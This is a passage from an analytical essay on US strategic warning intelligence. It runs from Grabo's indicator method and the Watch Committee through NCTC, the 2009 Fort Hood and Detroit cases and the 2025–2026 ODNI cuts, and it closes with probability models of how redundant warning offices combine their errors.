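For the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, Grabo answered yes to all five questions. Egypt's 1973 attack on Israel was harder to anticipate with these questions. The Israelis considered a major attack unlikely because they believed Egypt could not win. They were largely right about Egypt's strength, though wrong to think its army could not even cross the Suez Canal. But President Anwar Sadat had judged, correctly, that even a military failure would bring the political result he wanted. The usefulness of the questions therefore depends on how well the analyst understands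 what the adversary would count as success.

Finally, the analysts report their judgement. Most routine reports find no threat. Grabo compared them to insurance, because they at least ensure that someone has examined the evidence.

### Costly and ambiguous signs

The indicators in this short list come from Grabo's examples. The last column applies Grabo's argument that expensive preparations are stronger evidence of real intent, because a government that only wants to bluff can do so more cheaply.

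| Indicator | Other possible explanations | Cost of staging it as a bluff |
|---|---|---|
| Long meetings of the top leadership | A domestic crisis | Almost none |
| More hostile broadcasts about a disputed area | Routine propaganda | Very low |
| Much tighter police controls | Civil unrest | Low |
| An alert, or the movement of a few regiments | An exercise or a show of force | Fairly low |
| Movement of major ground units over hundreds of miles | Defence against an expected attack | High |
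| Call-up of half a million reservists for extended duty | Defence against an expected attack | Very high, because the economy loses their labour |
| Full national mobilisation and the creation of wartime commands | Very few, since this almost never happens in peacetime | Very high |
| Release of nuclear weapons to military commanders | Very few | Little money, but great danger |

Costly military preparations show that leaders take a problem seriously, although they may be expecting an attack rather than planning one. Political signs are easier to produce and harder to interpret, but analysts need them. Analysts would probably dismiss a partial mobilisation as an exercise in a calm year, but they would be gravely concerned by the same mobilisation during a political crisis. Grabo concluded that warning had failed more often because people misunderstood an adversary's political aims than because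 they lacked military evidence.

Indicators are a poor guide to timing. Analysts used to classify them as signs of long-range, intermediate or short-range preparations, but mostly stopped because the categories were misleading. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border on 7 and 8 May and waited there for over three months. In 1956, the Soviet Union took only a few days to prepare to suppress the Hungarian revolt.

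The method also depends on preparations that outsiders can see. On 13 August 1961, the East Germans closed the border between East and West Berlin after preparing almost in view of Western patrols. American officials believed they had better sources in East Berlin than anywhere else in the communist world. Analysts had studied the available indications carefully, but these pointed to a different measure, stopping East Germans from entering Berlin at all.

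### The Watch Committee, 1950 to 1975

Within weeks of North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950, an interagency committee was meeting regularly to review indications, according to Grabo's *Warning Intelligence* (1987). It soon became known as the Watch Committee. Its members were senior officers from the main intelligence agencies, and the Deputy Director of Central Intelligence chaired it, according to *Monitoring of War Indicators*, an article released by the CIA. The committee normally met once a week but could meet daily in a crisis, and it had a permanent staff of 25 at the National Indications Center. The Director and the agency heads remained ultimately responsible for warning but had in effect delegated the work to the committee.

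In November 1950, early in its history, the committee correctly judged that China would probably intervene in Korea, but the judgement had no effect. Grabo recalls someone saying at a meeting that indications analysts had forecast both this intervention and the North Korean invasion. A newcomer replied that they could not have done a very good job, "because no one believed you". The claim about the invasion is doubtful, since Grabo also writes that American intelligence was not even alert to the possibility when North Korea invaded.

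Several weeks before the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia on 20 August 1968, the warning system centred on the Watch Committee reported that Soviet forces were ready to intervene if the Kremlin considered it necessary. Euan Davis offers this as an example of what officials can reasonably expect from strategic warning. The warning was accurate, but it did not indicate how likely an invasion was, because it left open whether the Kremlin would consider one necessary. Analysts disagreed on that question. By mid-July, some thought the Soviet Union would not risk its improving relations with the United States and its standing with communist parties in the West, while others thought it would do anything to keep control of Czechoslovakia.

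Cuba in 1962 was harder for a system built to detect preparations for attack, because the Soviet Union was secretly placing missiles in an allied country and did not intend to go to war. It sent thousands of combat troops, with tanks, aircraft and missile regiments, and Grabo writes that no rumour of this reached the West from inside the Soviet Union. Analysts could tell that something unusual was happening only because the force had to travel by sea. In September the agencies jointly estimated that the Soviet Union would not put nuclear weapons in Cuba. The agencies discovered the missiles on 15 October. Grabo found that experts on the Soviet Union had been the least willing to believe it would place them there.

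In both 1962 and 1968, analysts had to decide what Soviet leaders wanted, and an interagency committee was poorly suited to settle this. Each agency usually agreed on its position beforehand, so the members compared positions and spent less time on the evidence. An agency that disagreed could add a dissenting footnote. But Grabo observed that a minority within every agency often held the most accurate view, and such a minority had no agency to write a footnote for it.

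Criticism of the committee grew in the early 1970s. CIA's *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* (1975), an internal memorandum, traces the last round of criticism to a study commissioned in late 1972, which led to a critical CIA report in 1974. Officers who had taken part in the committee's work still wanted a joint body to prod the agencies. They thought it should concentrate on direct threats, especially from the Soviet Union and China, and work closer to the analysts and communications it relied on. Critics disliked the committee's "least common denominator approach", which produced only conclusions that every agency could accept. The agencies agreed on a replacement in February 1975, and it began work on 3 March.

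### The Strategic Warning Staff and the warning officer

The new arrangement consisted of a Special Assistant to the Director of Central Intelligence and a Strategic Warning Staff of ten analysts, drawn from seven agencies and based in the Pentagon. The agencies had to send the staff all relevant information. The staff had to note major disagreements but could publish its own interpretation. Warnings normally went to the Director, who would inform the president, but in an emergency the Special Assistant could send one straight to the president.

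On paper, this arrangement nearly passed the five-part test of a responsible office. The Special Assistant and the staff had access to information, a duty to judge it, a way to ask for more and a route to the president, and a working group was to review the whole process. But their remit covered only military action abroad by the Soviet Union, its Warsaw Pact allies, China or North Korea. Egypt and Syria had surprised Israel only 17 months earlier, and a repeat of that attack would have fallen outside the remit unless one of the listed countries became involved.

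The arrangement soon weakened. When a CIA working group reviewed the system in response to questions from the House intelligence committee, it found only two national bodies "clearly responsible for warning", according to CIA's *The DCI's Role in Warning and Crisis*. These were the Strategic Warning Staff and the post of Special Assistant, which was vacant.

In 1978 the Director of Central Intelligence replaced the Special Assistant with a National Intelligence Officer for Warning. The Director's directive *National Intelligence Warning* (1979) then established a National Intelligence Warning System. The officer had to chair a working group, oversee the warning work of the other National Intelligence Officers, supervise the Strategic Warning Staff and encourage a "warning consciousness" throughout the Intelligence Community. The duties were broad, but many involved overseeing or encouraging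 people who worked for someone else.

The Strategic Warning Staff now had positions for twelve professionals and five clerks but could not fill them all, according to CIA's *Quo Vadis the Strategic Warning Staff*. In July 1980, the CIA memorandum *The Strategic Warning Staff* called it "floundering". The State Department had no representative on it, despite a written plea to the department the previous November. Grabo reported in 1987 that overall direction of national warning had passed to the warning officer, a post that one holder called "something undescribable" in *Warning and Crisis Management*.

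The post ended in 2011 under James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence. He was cutting functions that neither law nor executive order required, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Office of Director of National Intelligence to be Downsized*. He also wanted managers for every region and subject, each accountable for all the intelligence agencies' work on it, according to *Change and Continuity*. Both policies left less room for an officer whose only subject was warning, but that does not prove they were why the post was closed.

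### Should every analyst be a warning analyst?

The CIA has long held that "every analyst is a warning analyst". Jack Davis, the CIA veteran who assessed the warnings before 9/11, thought this was probably true "if intent rather than effect is the standard". Making every analyst responsible for warning exposes an agency to the bystander effect that Proctor described.

Specialists have more time to look for a threat. During a crisis, ordinary analysts must read many new reports, give briefings and attend meetings, so they can rarely go back to what they received a month earlier. Grabo therefore wanted some analysts to do nothing but study indications. They could also keep files that seemed useless for years. For example, hardly anyone asked for studies of Soviet conduct during the Hungarian revolt until the summer of 1968, when the Soviet Union was threatening Czechoslovakia.

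Euan Davis illustrates how a warning analyst differs from other analysts with an imaginary country, Great Frusina, which threatens a small neighbour allied with the United States. The political analyst sees the threat as an attempt to win over discontented groups at home. The economic analyst works out how long Great Frusina would need to prepare, and the military analyst counts its units near the border. The warning analyst asks whether the dispute could be cover for a surprise attack on the United States, and checks where Great Frusina's submarines and bombers are and whether anyone is moving art treasures out of the capital. The other analysts are also supposed to consider such possibilities, but doing so is the warning analyst's only duty.

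Specialists also have less invested in established views of a country. In the mid-1950s, a highly capable supervisor of political intelligence on the Soviet Union refused for weeks to accept that Moscow was about to export arms to the Middle East. According to Grabo, the supervisor's reason was that Moscow had never exported arms outside the communist world.

But warning specialists know less about any one country, and colleagues may not take them seriously. Grabo acknowledged that many people in intelligence thought they raised false alarms to justify their jobs. Policymakers could be equally sceptical. Jack Davis mentions a senior official who resented warnings that he thought were issued to meet bureaucratic weekly deadlines and quotas.

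Davis therefore wanted ordinary analytic units to do most strategic warning, because they had the expertise, databases and contacts with policymakers. He kept a smaller role for the National Intelligence Officer for Warning, who could issue independent warnings and give analysts a temporary place to work away from the pressures of their own units. Such a place would help analysts whose warnings seemed to discredit their colleagues' conclusions.

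Davis's own account of the 1990s shows the main danger of relying on ordinary units for warning. When the agencies lost staff after the Cold War, strategic warning and other in-depth work seemed to suffer much more than day-to-day support for officials. After the attacks of 2001, intelligence leaders moved more analysts to tactical warning. Davis hoped that managers would protect the longer-term work, which they had failed to do before.

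Davis also wanted policymakers to help choose the subjects of warnings and select and monitor the indicators. They might then be less likely to reject an unwelcome conclusion, because they would recognise their own reasoning in it. He accepted that officials could use this influence to distort the analysis, and cited Vietnam in the 1960s and Central America in the 1980s as cases where people had not always kept the two roles separate.

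It is hard to tell whether warnings are more accurate when a specialist is responsible for them or when all analysts are, because, as Davis (2002) pointed out, neither the CIA's analytic directorate nor its critics have kept a tally of successful ones. Proctor still listed the question among the field's key debates in 2024. Accountability is a stronger argument for a specialist. An inquiry can ask a warning officer what he told the president and when, but it cannot usefully ask thousands of analysts. The specialist would still need help from regional and technical experts to judge the evidence well.

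### A proposed office for unexpected military capabilities

Most indicator lists assumed that analysts already knew what kind of attack they feared. In 2008 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, studied surprises that come from an adversary's new capabilities, or from new uses of old ones. John and Stein (2010), in *Report of the Defense Science Board 2008 Summer Study on Capability Surprise*, concluded that the biggest problem, harder than imagining possible surprises, was deciding which ones to act on and how much to do about each.

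John and Stein, who chaired the study, distinguished between two kinds of surprise. "Known surprises" were dangers the country should have seen coming but had not adequately prepared for. In 2008 these included threats in space, cyber attacks and nuclear weapons. "Surprising surprises" were hidden among hundreds or thousands of other possibilities, too many for the country to pursue. Even a simple weapon could have large effects. In Iraq, the United States' apparent inability to cope with improvised bombs weakened public support for the war.

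The study recommended creating a Capability Assessment, Warning and Response Office in the Defense Department. It would warn the department's leaders about dangerous new capabilities and suggest responses, with help from a cell supplied by the national warning office. A separate office would get new equipment to the forces quickly. The study also proposed a "red team" to challenge the department's policies and strategies.

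The Watch Committee's only task had been to judge whether an attack was coming. The proposed office would also have presented options, which might have made its warnings easier to act on. Having to present options could equally have drawn the office towards threats for which it had a solution ready.

The Board could only advise, and no office of that name appears to have opened. The study's supporting papers came out in January 2010, and by the end of 2011 the post of National Intelligence Officer for Warning no longer existed either.

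## The Director of National Intelligence and the National Counterterrorism Center since 2004

When the warning officer's post ended in 2011, the United States already had a newer office, the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), with a legal duty to pool intelligence, though only on terrorism. Congress had established the NCTC in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which President George W. Bush signed in December 2004. The Act also created a Director of National Intelligence (DNI) to lead the Intelligence Community and an Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to support the director.

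### What the 2004 Act gave and withheld

President Bush set up NCTC by executive order in August 2004, about a month after the 9/11 Commission recommended it. It absorbed a smaller center that had been combining reports of terrorist threats for about a year. Congress then gave NCTC the main responsibility for combining and analysing whatever intelligence any part of the government held on terrorism, as the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) recounts. In 2001 the CIA held the cables about Khalid al-Mihdhar's travel and the FBI held the flight-school leads, but under the new law one office was supposed to consider intelligence from both agencies.

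The Act put two limits on NCTC. Intelligence that concerns only domestic terrorists stayed with the FBI. NCTC can also draw up plans and assign roles to other agencies, but it "may not direct the execution of counterterrorism operations". The Commission had wanted it to have a larger part in operations. Had NCTC existed with these powers in August 2001, it could have assigned the FBI to find Mihdhar, but it could not have ordered the New York office to treat the search as urgent.

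The DNI took over two of George Tenet's three former jobs, managing the Intelligence Community and serving as the president's principal intelligence adviser. A separate director ran the CIA. Tenet later wrote that there was a strong case that the three roles had been "too much for any one person", but he also warned against creating a new structure without thinking through its effects.

The new Director had more say over intelligence spending than Tenet had, but did not control it. The DNI puts together the national intelligence budget, but once Congress has approved the money, the DNI needs a department head's consent to take $150 million or more from an agency in a year, or 5% or more of its intelligence budget. The Act also required the president to ensure that the DNI's powers did not override the legal responsibilities of department heads. The NSA and the other large military intelligence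 agencies therefore stayed under the Secretary of Defense. Losing the CIA also weakened the new Director, because it was the one agency that earlier Directors had been able to command.

On paper, NCTC came closer than any of its predecessors to meeting the five-part test of a responsible office, at least for terrorism from abroad. It had a legal right to the information and a duty to assess it. Its director required Senate confirmation and reported to the DNI on intelligence and to the president on joint planning.

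### Fort Hood and Detroit, 2009

On 5 November 2009, Army major Nidal Hasan killed 13 people and injured more than 30 at Fort Hood, a base in Texas. According to reports at the time, Hasan had been in contact with a known terrorist in Yemen, and not every agency had that information. Under the 2004 Act's division of work, the case did not clearly belong to one agency. Hasan was an American officer on an American base, but his contact was abroad, so the FBI, the Defense Department and NCTC each had reason to be interested in him. Senator Susan Collins said the attack raised the question of whether unnecessary restrictions were keeping agencies from sharing information.

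Seven weeks later, on Christmas Day, a young Nigerian, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, tried to set off a bomb on Northwest Airlines Flight 253 as it approached Detroit, but the bomb failed to detonate. This time the relevant agencies had access to the evidence.

In November, Abdulmutallab's father had gone to the American embassy in Nigeria because he feared that his son had come under the influence of extremists and was in Yemen. NCTC entered the son's name in its central database of known and suspected terrorists, but nobody moved it to the shorter lists used to keep people off aircraft. Abdulmutallab also had a valid American visa. Separately, the intelligence agencies had reports that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was preparing attacks, and fragments of information about a Nigerian working with the group, including part of a name. The House committee quotes a finding that information about him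 "was available to all-source analysts at the CIA and NCTC" before the flight.

Several things kept anyone from joining these pieces:

- Staff at NCTC and the CIA who were responsible for watchlists did not search every database they could have used, and an intelligence report about Abdulmutallab went out late.
- Analysts, at NCTC and elsewhere, concentrated on threats to American interests in Yemen more than on threats to the United States itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC)*.
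- Analysts lacked adequate technology for searching the data, as CBS News noted in its account of the Senate's investigation.

President Barack Obama said the government failed to detect the plot to bomb a Detroit-bound airliner on December 25, 2009, because of "a failure to integrate and understand the intelligence that we already had". A preliminary White House review (2010) blamed human errors and "a series of systematic breakdowns". Senate investigators listed fourteen points of failure, according to The Weekly Standard's *The System Failed* (2010).

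The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) found that in practice no agency saw itself as responsible for tracking and identifying every terrorist threat, even though five years before the attack Congress had given NCTC the duty to integrate all terrorism intelligence. The committee also concluded that NCTC did not have the organisation or resources its missions required.

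The law had made NCTC responsible as an institution, but it did not assign any particular analyst to find out who the father was worried about and whether other reports mentioned the same man. The CIA had its own terrorism analysts and watchlisting staff, so people at each organization could reasonably suppose that someone at the other was doing the work. Dozens of people had read the cables about Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi in 2000, and they too could suppose that someone else was following up. NCTC afterwards created a group of analysts to pursue individual leads and a team to fill gaps in the records used for watchlists.

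The fragments were harder to connect at the time than they look in hindsight, because analysts were dealing with many other names and threats. A panel led by former acting CIA chief John McLaughlin, which reviewed both 2009 cases for the DNI, found missed opportunities that "could have increased the odds" of detecting Hasan or Abdulmutallab, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Lessons from the 2009 Fort Hood Shooting*. But officials did not need to predict the bombing to act. The father's warning and a fuller search might have been enough to justify questioning Abdulmutallab before he boarded, which would have done little harm if he had posed no threat.

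The two cases called for different remedies. Before the Fort Hood shooting, agencies seem not to have pooled all their information, whereas before the Detroit attempt the information was available but analysts failed to judge what it meant. In 2012 the DNI, the attorney general and NCTC issued guidelines that expanded NCTC's ability to obtain, keep and analyse information from other federal databases. This helps more with a case like Fort Hood than with one like Detroit, which it may even make harder by giving analysts more to search.

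### The verdict on NCTC in 2026

The House Intelligence Committee published its review on 31 August 2026, shortly before the 25th anniversary of 9/11. The committee acknowledged that NCTC had "experienced some hiccups" but judged it effective and wanted it to remain independent of other agencies and departments.

The committee was less sure that NCTC has all the powers it needs. Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations, testified in May 2026 that it was "a dangerous anachronism" to bar the main agency that analyses terrorist threats from countering domestic terrorism. Foreign and domestic threats are harder to separate when someone in Texas can take inspiration from a preacher in Yemen. But ending the distinction would allow an intelligence center to collect and keep more information about Americans. The committee left open whether the government had found the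 right balance between security and privacy.

In NCTC's defence, the committee pointed out that people inspired but not directed by foreign groups had carried out many of the attacks since 2004. Such people may never send the messages or make the journeys that intelligence agencies are good at detecting. The 9/11 Commission had written that no president could promise to prevent another catastrophic attack.

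The committee also argued that many of NCTC's successes probably go unreported, because publicity could expose sources or methods. This makes the public record look worse than the real one. Suppose an office learns of 50 plots and helps to stop 45 of them. If all five failures but only five of the successes become public, an outsider would conclude that the office fails half the time, when its true failure rate is 10%.

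Secrecy can also hide a poor record, since outsiders cannot check a claim that an office has prevented attacks. Even when a plot fails, the warning system may deserve no credit, as in the Detroit attack, which failed because the bomb did not work. Members of the House committee can see classified evidence, so their judgement counts for more than an outsider's. But in their discussion of NCTC, they do not say how many plots were stopped or estimate how many the FBI and the CIA would have stopped without it. The published evidence shows that NCTC fixed some of the gaps of 2001, but not how much safer it has made the country.

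### Three concerns about the DNI

The committee also supported keeping the DNI and thought the case for the post was as compelling in 2026 as after 9/11. But it had three concerns about how the arrangement works.

The first was inconsistent management of the Intelligence Community, which the committee considers the DNI's main job. In 2011 the two leaders of the 9/11 Commission were dismayed that the DNI had not become the driving force for integration they had envisaged. They called the DNI's role in budgets and personnel "lamentably ambiguous". Hoffman recalled their verdict at the May hearing and thought their concerns had arguably not abated. In 1947 Congress had similarly made the Director of Central Intelligence responsible for coordinating agencies that answered to someone else.

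Second, ODNI had grown too large. The Commission had expected the Director to have a "relatively small staff of several hundred people", and by early 2025 ODNI employed about 2,000. The two figures are not quite comparable, because ODNI also houses NCTC, which the Commission had not counted in the Director's own staff. Still, witnesses with different backgrounds agreed that it had grown too much. Jamil Jaffer, who runs a national security institute at George Mason University, wanted it to concentrate on budgets, authorities and integration. John Pistole, a former deputy director of the FBI, called ODNI a great idea that had probably outgrown its usefulness in terms of size.

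The committee's last concern was whether the DNI really serves as the president's principal intelligence adviser. The law gives the DNI that role, but some presidents have preferred to listen to the CIA director, who commands spies and covert operations and leads a much older institution. People interviewed for the review said the real principal adviser seemed to change with every administration. *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* (Lynch, 2026) cites NBC News reporting that the administration often marginalised ODNI during Tulsi Gabbard's time as Director, from February 2025 to June 2026.

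This third problem matters a good deal for warning because an office can pool the evidence and judge it correctly, yet still fail to get its judgement to a president who is listening to someone else. The 2004 Act could give the DNI a title and a right to advise, but it could not make a president trust the DNI. Two officials who both claim to be the principal adviser also have a reason to withhold news from each other.

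### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 Gabbard announced a plan called ODNI 2.0. The office had already shrunk from nearly 2,000 people to about 1,500, and the plan would leave about 1,300, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025). She reduced three centers, which covered foreign influence on American politics, cyber threats, and weapons proliferation and biosecurity, and moved their main functions elsewhere in ODNI. She also abolished the External Research Council and the Strategic Futures Group. The latter had produced long-range studies of global trends, which is close to strategic warning.

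ODNI mainly argued that the changes would reduce "bloat" by nearly half and save more than $700 million a year, and that some centers duplicated work done elsewhere. For example, parts of the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, already monitored foreign influence. Gabbard also accused the two abolished groups of "injecting partisan priorities" into intelligence work.

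A second series of cuts followed in the summer of 2026. Gabbard left in June, when her husband was ill, and President Donald Trump made Bill Pulte acting Director from 19 June. Pulte ran the federal agency that regulates mortgage finance and had no experience in intelligence. According to ABC News' *Trump's acting director of national intelligence begins firings at agency, sources say* (2026), Trump had asked him for an "immediate and needed downsizing of the office". Within days Pulte had dismissed six people and sent 45 back to the agencies that had lent them to ODNI. A source quoted in CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (2026) said these people had no tasks or outdated ones. By 28 July Pulte had announced a fifth round, which he said would bring the total reduction to about 30% in a matter of weeks.

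The government keeps ODNI's exact size secret, but the available reports of it are consistent. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026) is the source for January 2025, June 2026 and July 2026.

| Date | Approximate number of staff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2,000 | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Mid-August 2025 | 1,500 | Axios |
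| Mid-June 2026, when Gabbard left | 1,300 | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Late July 2026, before Pulte's last cuts | Little more than half the January 2025 figure | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| November 2026 | Fewer than 1,000 | Lynch, relaying NBC News |

Some Republicans wanted deeper cuts. Senator Tom Cotton, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, had proposed a limit of 650 full-time employees, according to MeriTalk's *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs*. The leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Mark Warner and Jim Himes, accepted that there was room for "responsible reductions" but argued that more large cuts could endanger ODNI's mission, and that an acting official should not restructure the office without consulting Congress. Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst who had worked in Trump's White House, complained that nobody had explained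 what ODNI should be, "other than it should be smaller".

Which offices were cut matters more for warning than the total number of cuts. Officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer in July that NCTC had not been significantly affected, although in June ABC's sources had expected heavy losses there. The National Intelligence Council fared much worse. About 20 of its people left or lost their posts, including the senior officers who oversaw analysis of Russia, China and Europe, and its head went on administrative leave.

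These losses weaken one of ODNI's reasons for reducing the specialised centers in 2025, which was that the Council already covered some of their subjects. A year later, the Council lost much of its senior staff. Removing one of two offices that do the same work may save money without leaving a gap, but only if the other keeps the people it needs.

The cuts also save less than one would expect from the staff numbers. Much of ODNI's workforce is on loan from the CIA and other agencies, and the government still has to pay an analyst who goes back to the CIA. ODNI then has one fewer person who knows what the CIA has and whom to ask for it, although the country keeps that analyst's knowledge. Cotton's supporters could reply that a small staff with real authority would coordinate better than a large one without it. The cuts did not test that idea, because they gave the DNI no more control over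 the agencies' budgets. According to The Daily Wire's *Hours Ahead of His Replacement as Spy Czar* (2026), critics feared that ODNI would be too weak to rein in the FBI and the CIA.

The dispute over Pulte also affected intelligence collection. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress must periodically renew, allows the government to collect the digital communications of foreigners abroad. Democrats refused to negotiate a renewal until there was a permanent DNI, while Trump tied renewal to an unrelated voter identification bill. The authority had expired by the time the Senate confirmed a new Director, according to Roll Call's *Jay Clayton confirmed as director of national intelligence* (2026).

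The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton on 28 July 2026 by 51 votes to 47, with no Democrat in favour, and he took office in August. Clayton had been the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan and, before that, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. At his confirmation hearing he said that ODNI should focus on oversight and coordination and not expand into operations, according to IANS's *Trump's DNI pick vows leaner spy office, stronger coordination* (2026). He declined to promise to restore the three specialised centers. Since October he has also held the White House's AI portfolio, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026).

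Clayton has reversed some of his predecessors' decisions. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that he cancelled a plan for a private dining room that would have displaced the person in charge of the president's daily briefing. In November NBC News reported that he was asking some former staff to return, so far mainly people ODNI had sent back to their home agencies. NBC's sources did not know how many he had approached.

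## One warning centre or several

ODNI defended its 2025 cuts partly by saying that other offices already did some of the same work. Two offices that judge the same danger cost more than one, but they are worth the extra money if one catches what the other misses. That depends on how many offices must agree before a warning is issued, and on whether they tend to be wrong in the same cases.

### Three judges and the rule for combining them

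Suppose an office decides each month whether an attack is coming. It misses 30% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 5% of the months when none is coming. The government adds two more offices with the same error rates, and the three make their mistakes independently.

Suppose three offices each miss 30% of dangers and raise a false alarm in 5% of quiet months, independently of one another. If any one of them can issue a warning, the government misses a danger only when all three do, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. But it also gets at least one false alarm in 1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) = 14.3% of quiet months.

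Requiring all three offices to agree has the opposite effect. All three recognise a danger only 34.3% of the time, so the government misses 65.7% of dangers, while the false alarm rate falls to about 0.01%. If only two must agree, the government misses the 21.6% of dangers that at least two offices miss, and the false alarm rate is 0.7%.

The table applies these rates to the 1,000 months of the earlier example on pooling, 20 of which precede an attack.

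| Who can sound the alarm | Dangers missed | False alarms in quiet months | Attacks missed, out of 20 | Number of false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single office | 30% | 5% | 6 | 49 | 22% |
| Any one of three | 2.7% | 14.3% | 0.5 | 140 | 12% |
| Any two of three | 21.6% | 0.7% | 4.3 | 7 | 69% |
| Only all three together | 65.7% | 0.01% | 13.1 | 0.1 | 98% |

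The two-of-three rule catches more attacks than a single office and raises fewer false alarms. The any-one rule catches almost four more attacks than the two-of-three rule but raises about 133 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if missing an attack does at least 35 times as much harm as a false alarm. That condition is easy to meet if an alarm means putting gun crews at their guns, but harder if it means calling up an army's reserves. Seven out of eight alarms under the any-one rule are also false, and a president who finds this out may stop listening.

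The idea that overlapping offices can make government more reliable owes much to the political scientist Martin Landau. His *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) describes an airliner that landed safely despite a rudder fault because the pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft, which Landau called "a very redundant system". Landau distrusted reorganisations that stripped an agency down in the name of economy. A lone office has no other office to disagree with it, and in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), Landau argued that in an organisation with only the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected".

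Landau's argument explains why a government might want several judges. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Sah and Stiglitz studied how the arrangement of the judges affects their errors. In what they call a polyarchy, a project goes ahead if any one unit approves it. In a hierarchy, it needs approval at every level. Polyarchies therefore accept more bad projects, and hierarchies reject more good ones. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), they added committees and worked out how much agreement a committee should require, given the costs of both kinds of error and of evaluating each project.

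Most intelligence agencies handle warnings through a hierarchy. An analyst has to convince a section head, who has to convince a director, who has to convince a minister. Each of these three reviews makes a false alarm less likely but adds a chance of losing a warning about a real attack, though managers may regard all three simply as safeguards.

### When the judges fail together

So far the three offices have made their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that in 6% of dangerous months something blinds all three at once, such as a false belief about the enemy that they all hold. Suppose also that each office still misses 30% of dangers overall, so its own record looks the same as before. When the shared cause is absent, each office must then miss about 25.5%. Under the any-one rule the government misses

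0.06 + 0.94 × 0.255³ ≈ 7.6%

of dangers, almost three times the earlier figure. A fourth office would reduce this only to 6.4%, while raising false alarms to 18.5% of quiet months. Even a hundred offices could not get below 6%.

This is a common-cause failure. An inspector could detect it only by checking whether the offices missed the same dangers, because each office's own record is 30% in both versions of the example. False alarms can also share a cause, such as the military exercise in the earlier example, and requiring two offices to agree does not filter those out.

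Adding a safeguard can create a new way for everything to fail at once. The political scientist Scott Sagan made this argument about guards at nuclear plants in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints his comparison with aircraft engines, in which 40% of engine failures also destroy the other engines, for example through fire. If each engine has a 1% chance of failing on a flight, an aircraft with one engine crashes on 1% of flights. With two engines, the figure is about 0.8%, nearly all of it from failures that destroy both engines. With three, it is about 1.2%, which is more dangerous than having one engine. Sagan reports that Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

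Each additional warning office that reads intercepted messages might catch something the others overlooked, but it also adds people who might reveal the interception. If the enemy finds out and changes its codes, every office loses the source.

Sagan's second problem, "social shirking", is close to Proctor's bystander effect. Unlike engines, people know when they have backups and may take less care, as Kimmel and Short each did in Hawaii. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, noted that earlier work on overlapping agencies had left out the agencies' choices about how hard to work, and built a model that included them.

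How much shirking it takes to cancel the benefit depends on the rule. Suppose a diligent office misses 30% of dangers and the offices make mistakes independently. If any one of the three offices can issue a warning, each would have to miss 67% of dangers before together they missed as many as one diligent office. If two of the three must agree, each would have to miss just over 36%, although the government would still have fewer false alarms. A government that requires its agencies to confirm one another's warnings therefore has more reason to worry about slackness than one that lets each warn alone.

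The third problem is overcompensation, which means taking greater risks because a backup exists. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Engineers feared that cold weather would stop a rubber seal in the booster rocket from closing properly. Managers at the rocket's manufacturer stopped supporting a launch delay after a NASA official reminded them of the second seal, but the cold affected both seals.

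In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan tested the three mechanisms by simulating a growing guard force. When the force grew faster than managers' ability to supervise it, infiltrators got in and security fell, which led to more hiring and more infiltration. Shirking wasted effort and made this worse. Overcompensation alone did not reduce security, but it left the system more exposed to infiltration. Because the model took its mechanisms from Sagan, it shows that they could have these effects, but not how large the effects are in real organisations.

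Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan's arguments show only that planners must think carefully about numbers, not that extra guards bring no substantial benefit. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a 2026 safety-engineering paper, is much more critical of redundancy, ranking it among the least effective and most costly ways to make a system safe. It recommends removing the hazard instead, for example by replacing a dangerous material. A warning office can't remove a foreign army, so it has fewer alternatives than an engineer. But it can still try simpler remedies first, such as recording who has received a message, which costs less than creating a second office to read it.

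### Posner's case against centralization

After 9/11, most reformers wanted more central control. Lederman, in *Restructuring the Intelligence Community*, called the existing structure a Cold War relic with "no one in charge". Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, was the best-known dissenter. He reviewed the 9/11 Commission's report in August 2004 and wrote two books on the reforms that followed.

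In a passage of the review reproduced in Dynamist Blog's *Dynamist Dissent on the 9/11 Commission*, Posner attributed the failure to assemble the evidence to causes other than the lack of a single chief. There was too much information for any linked set of databases to handle. Agencies had to limit what they shared because of moles such as Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow, and they hoarded information because it gave them power. He expected centralization to delay reports to the president, reduce the number of threats that received serious attention and deprive the president of "alternative interpretations of ambiguous and incomplete data".

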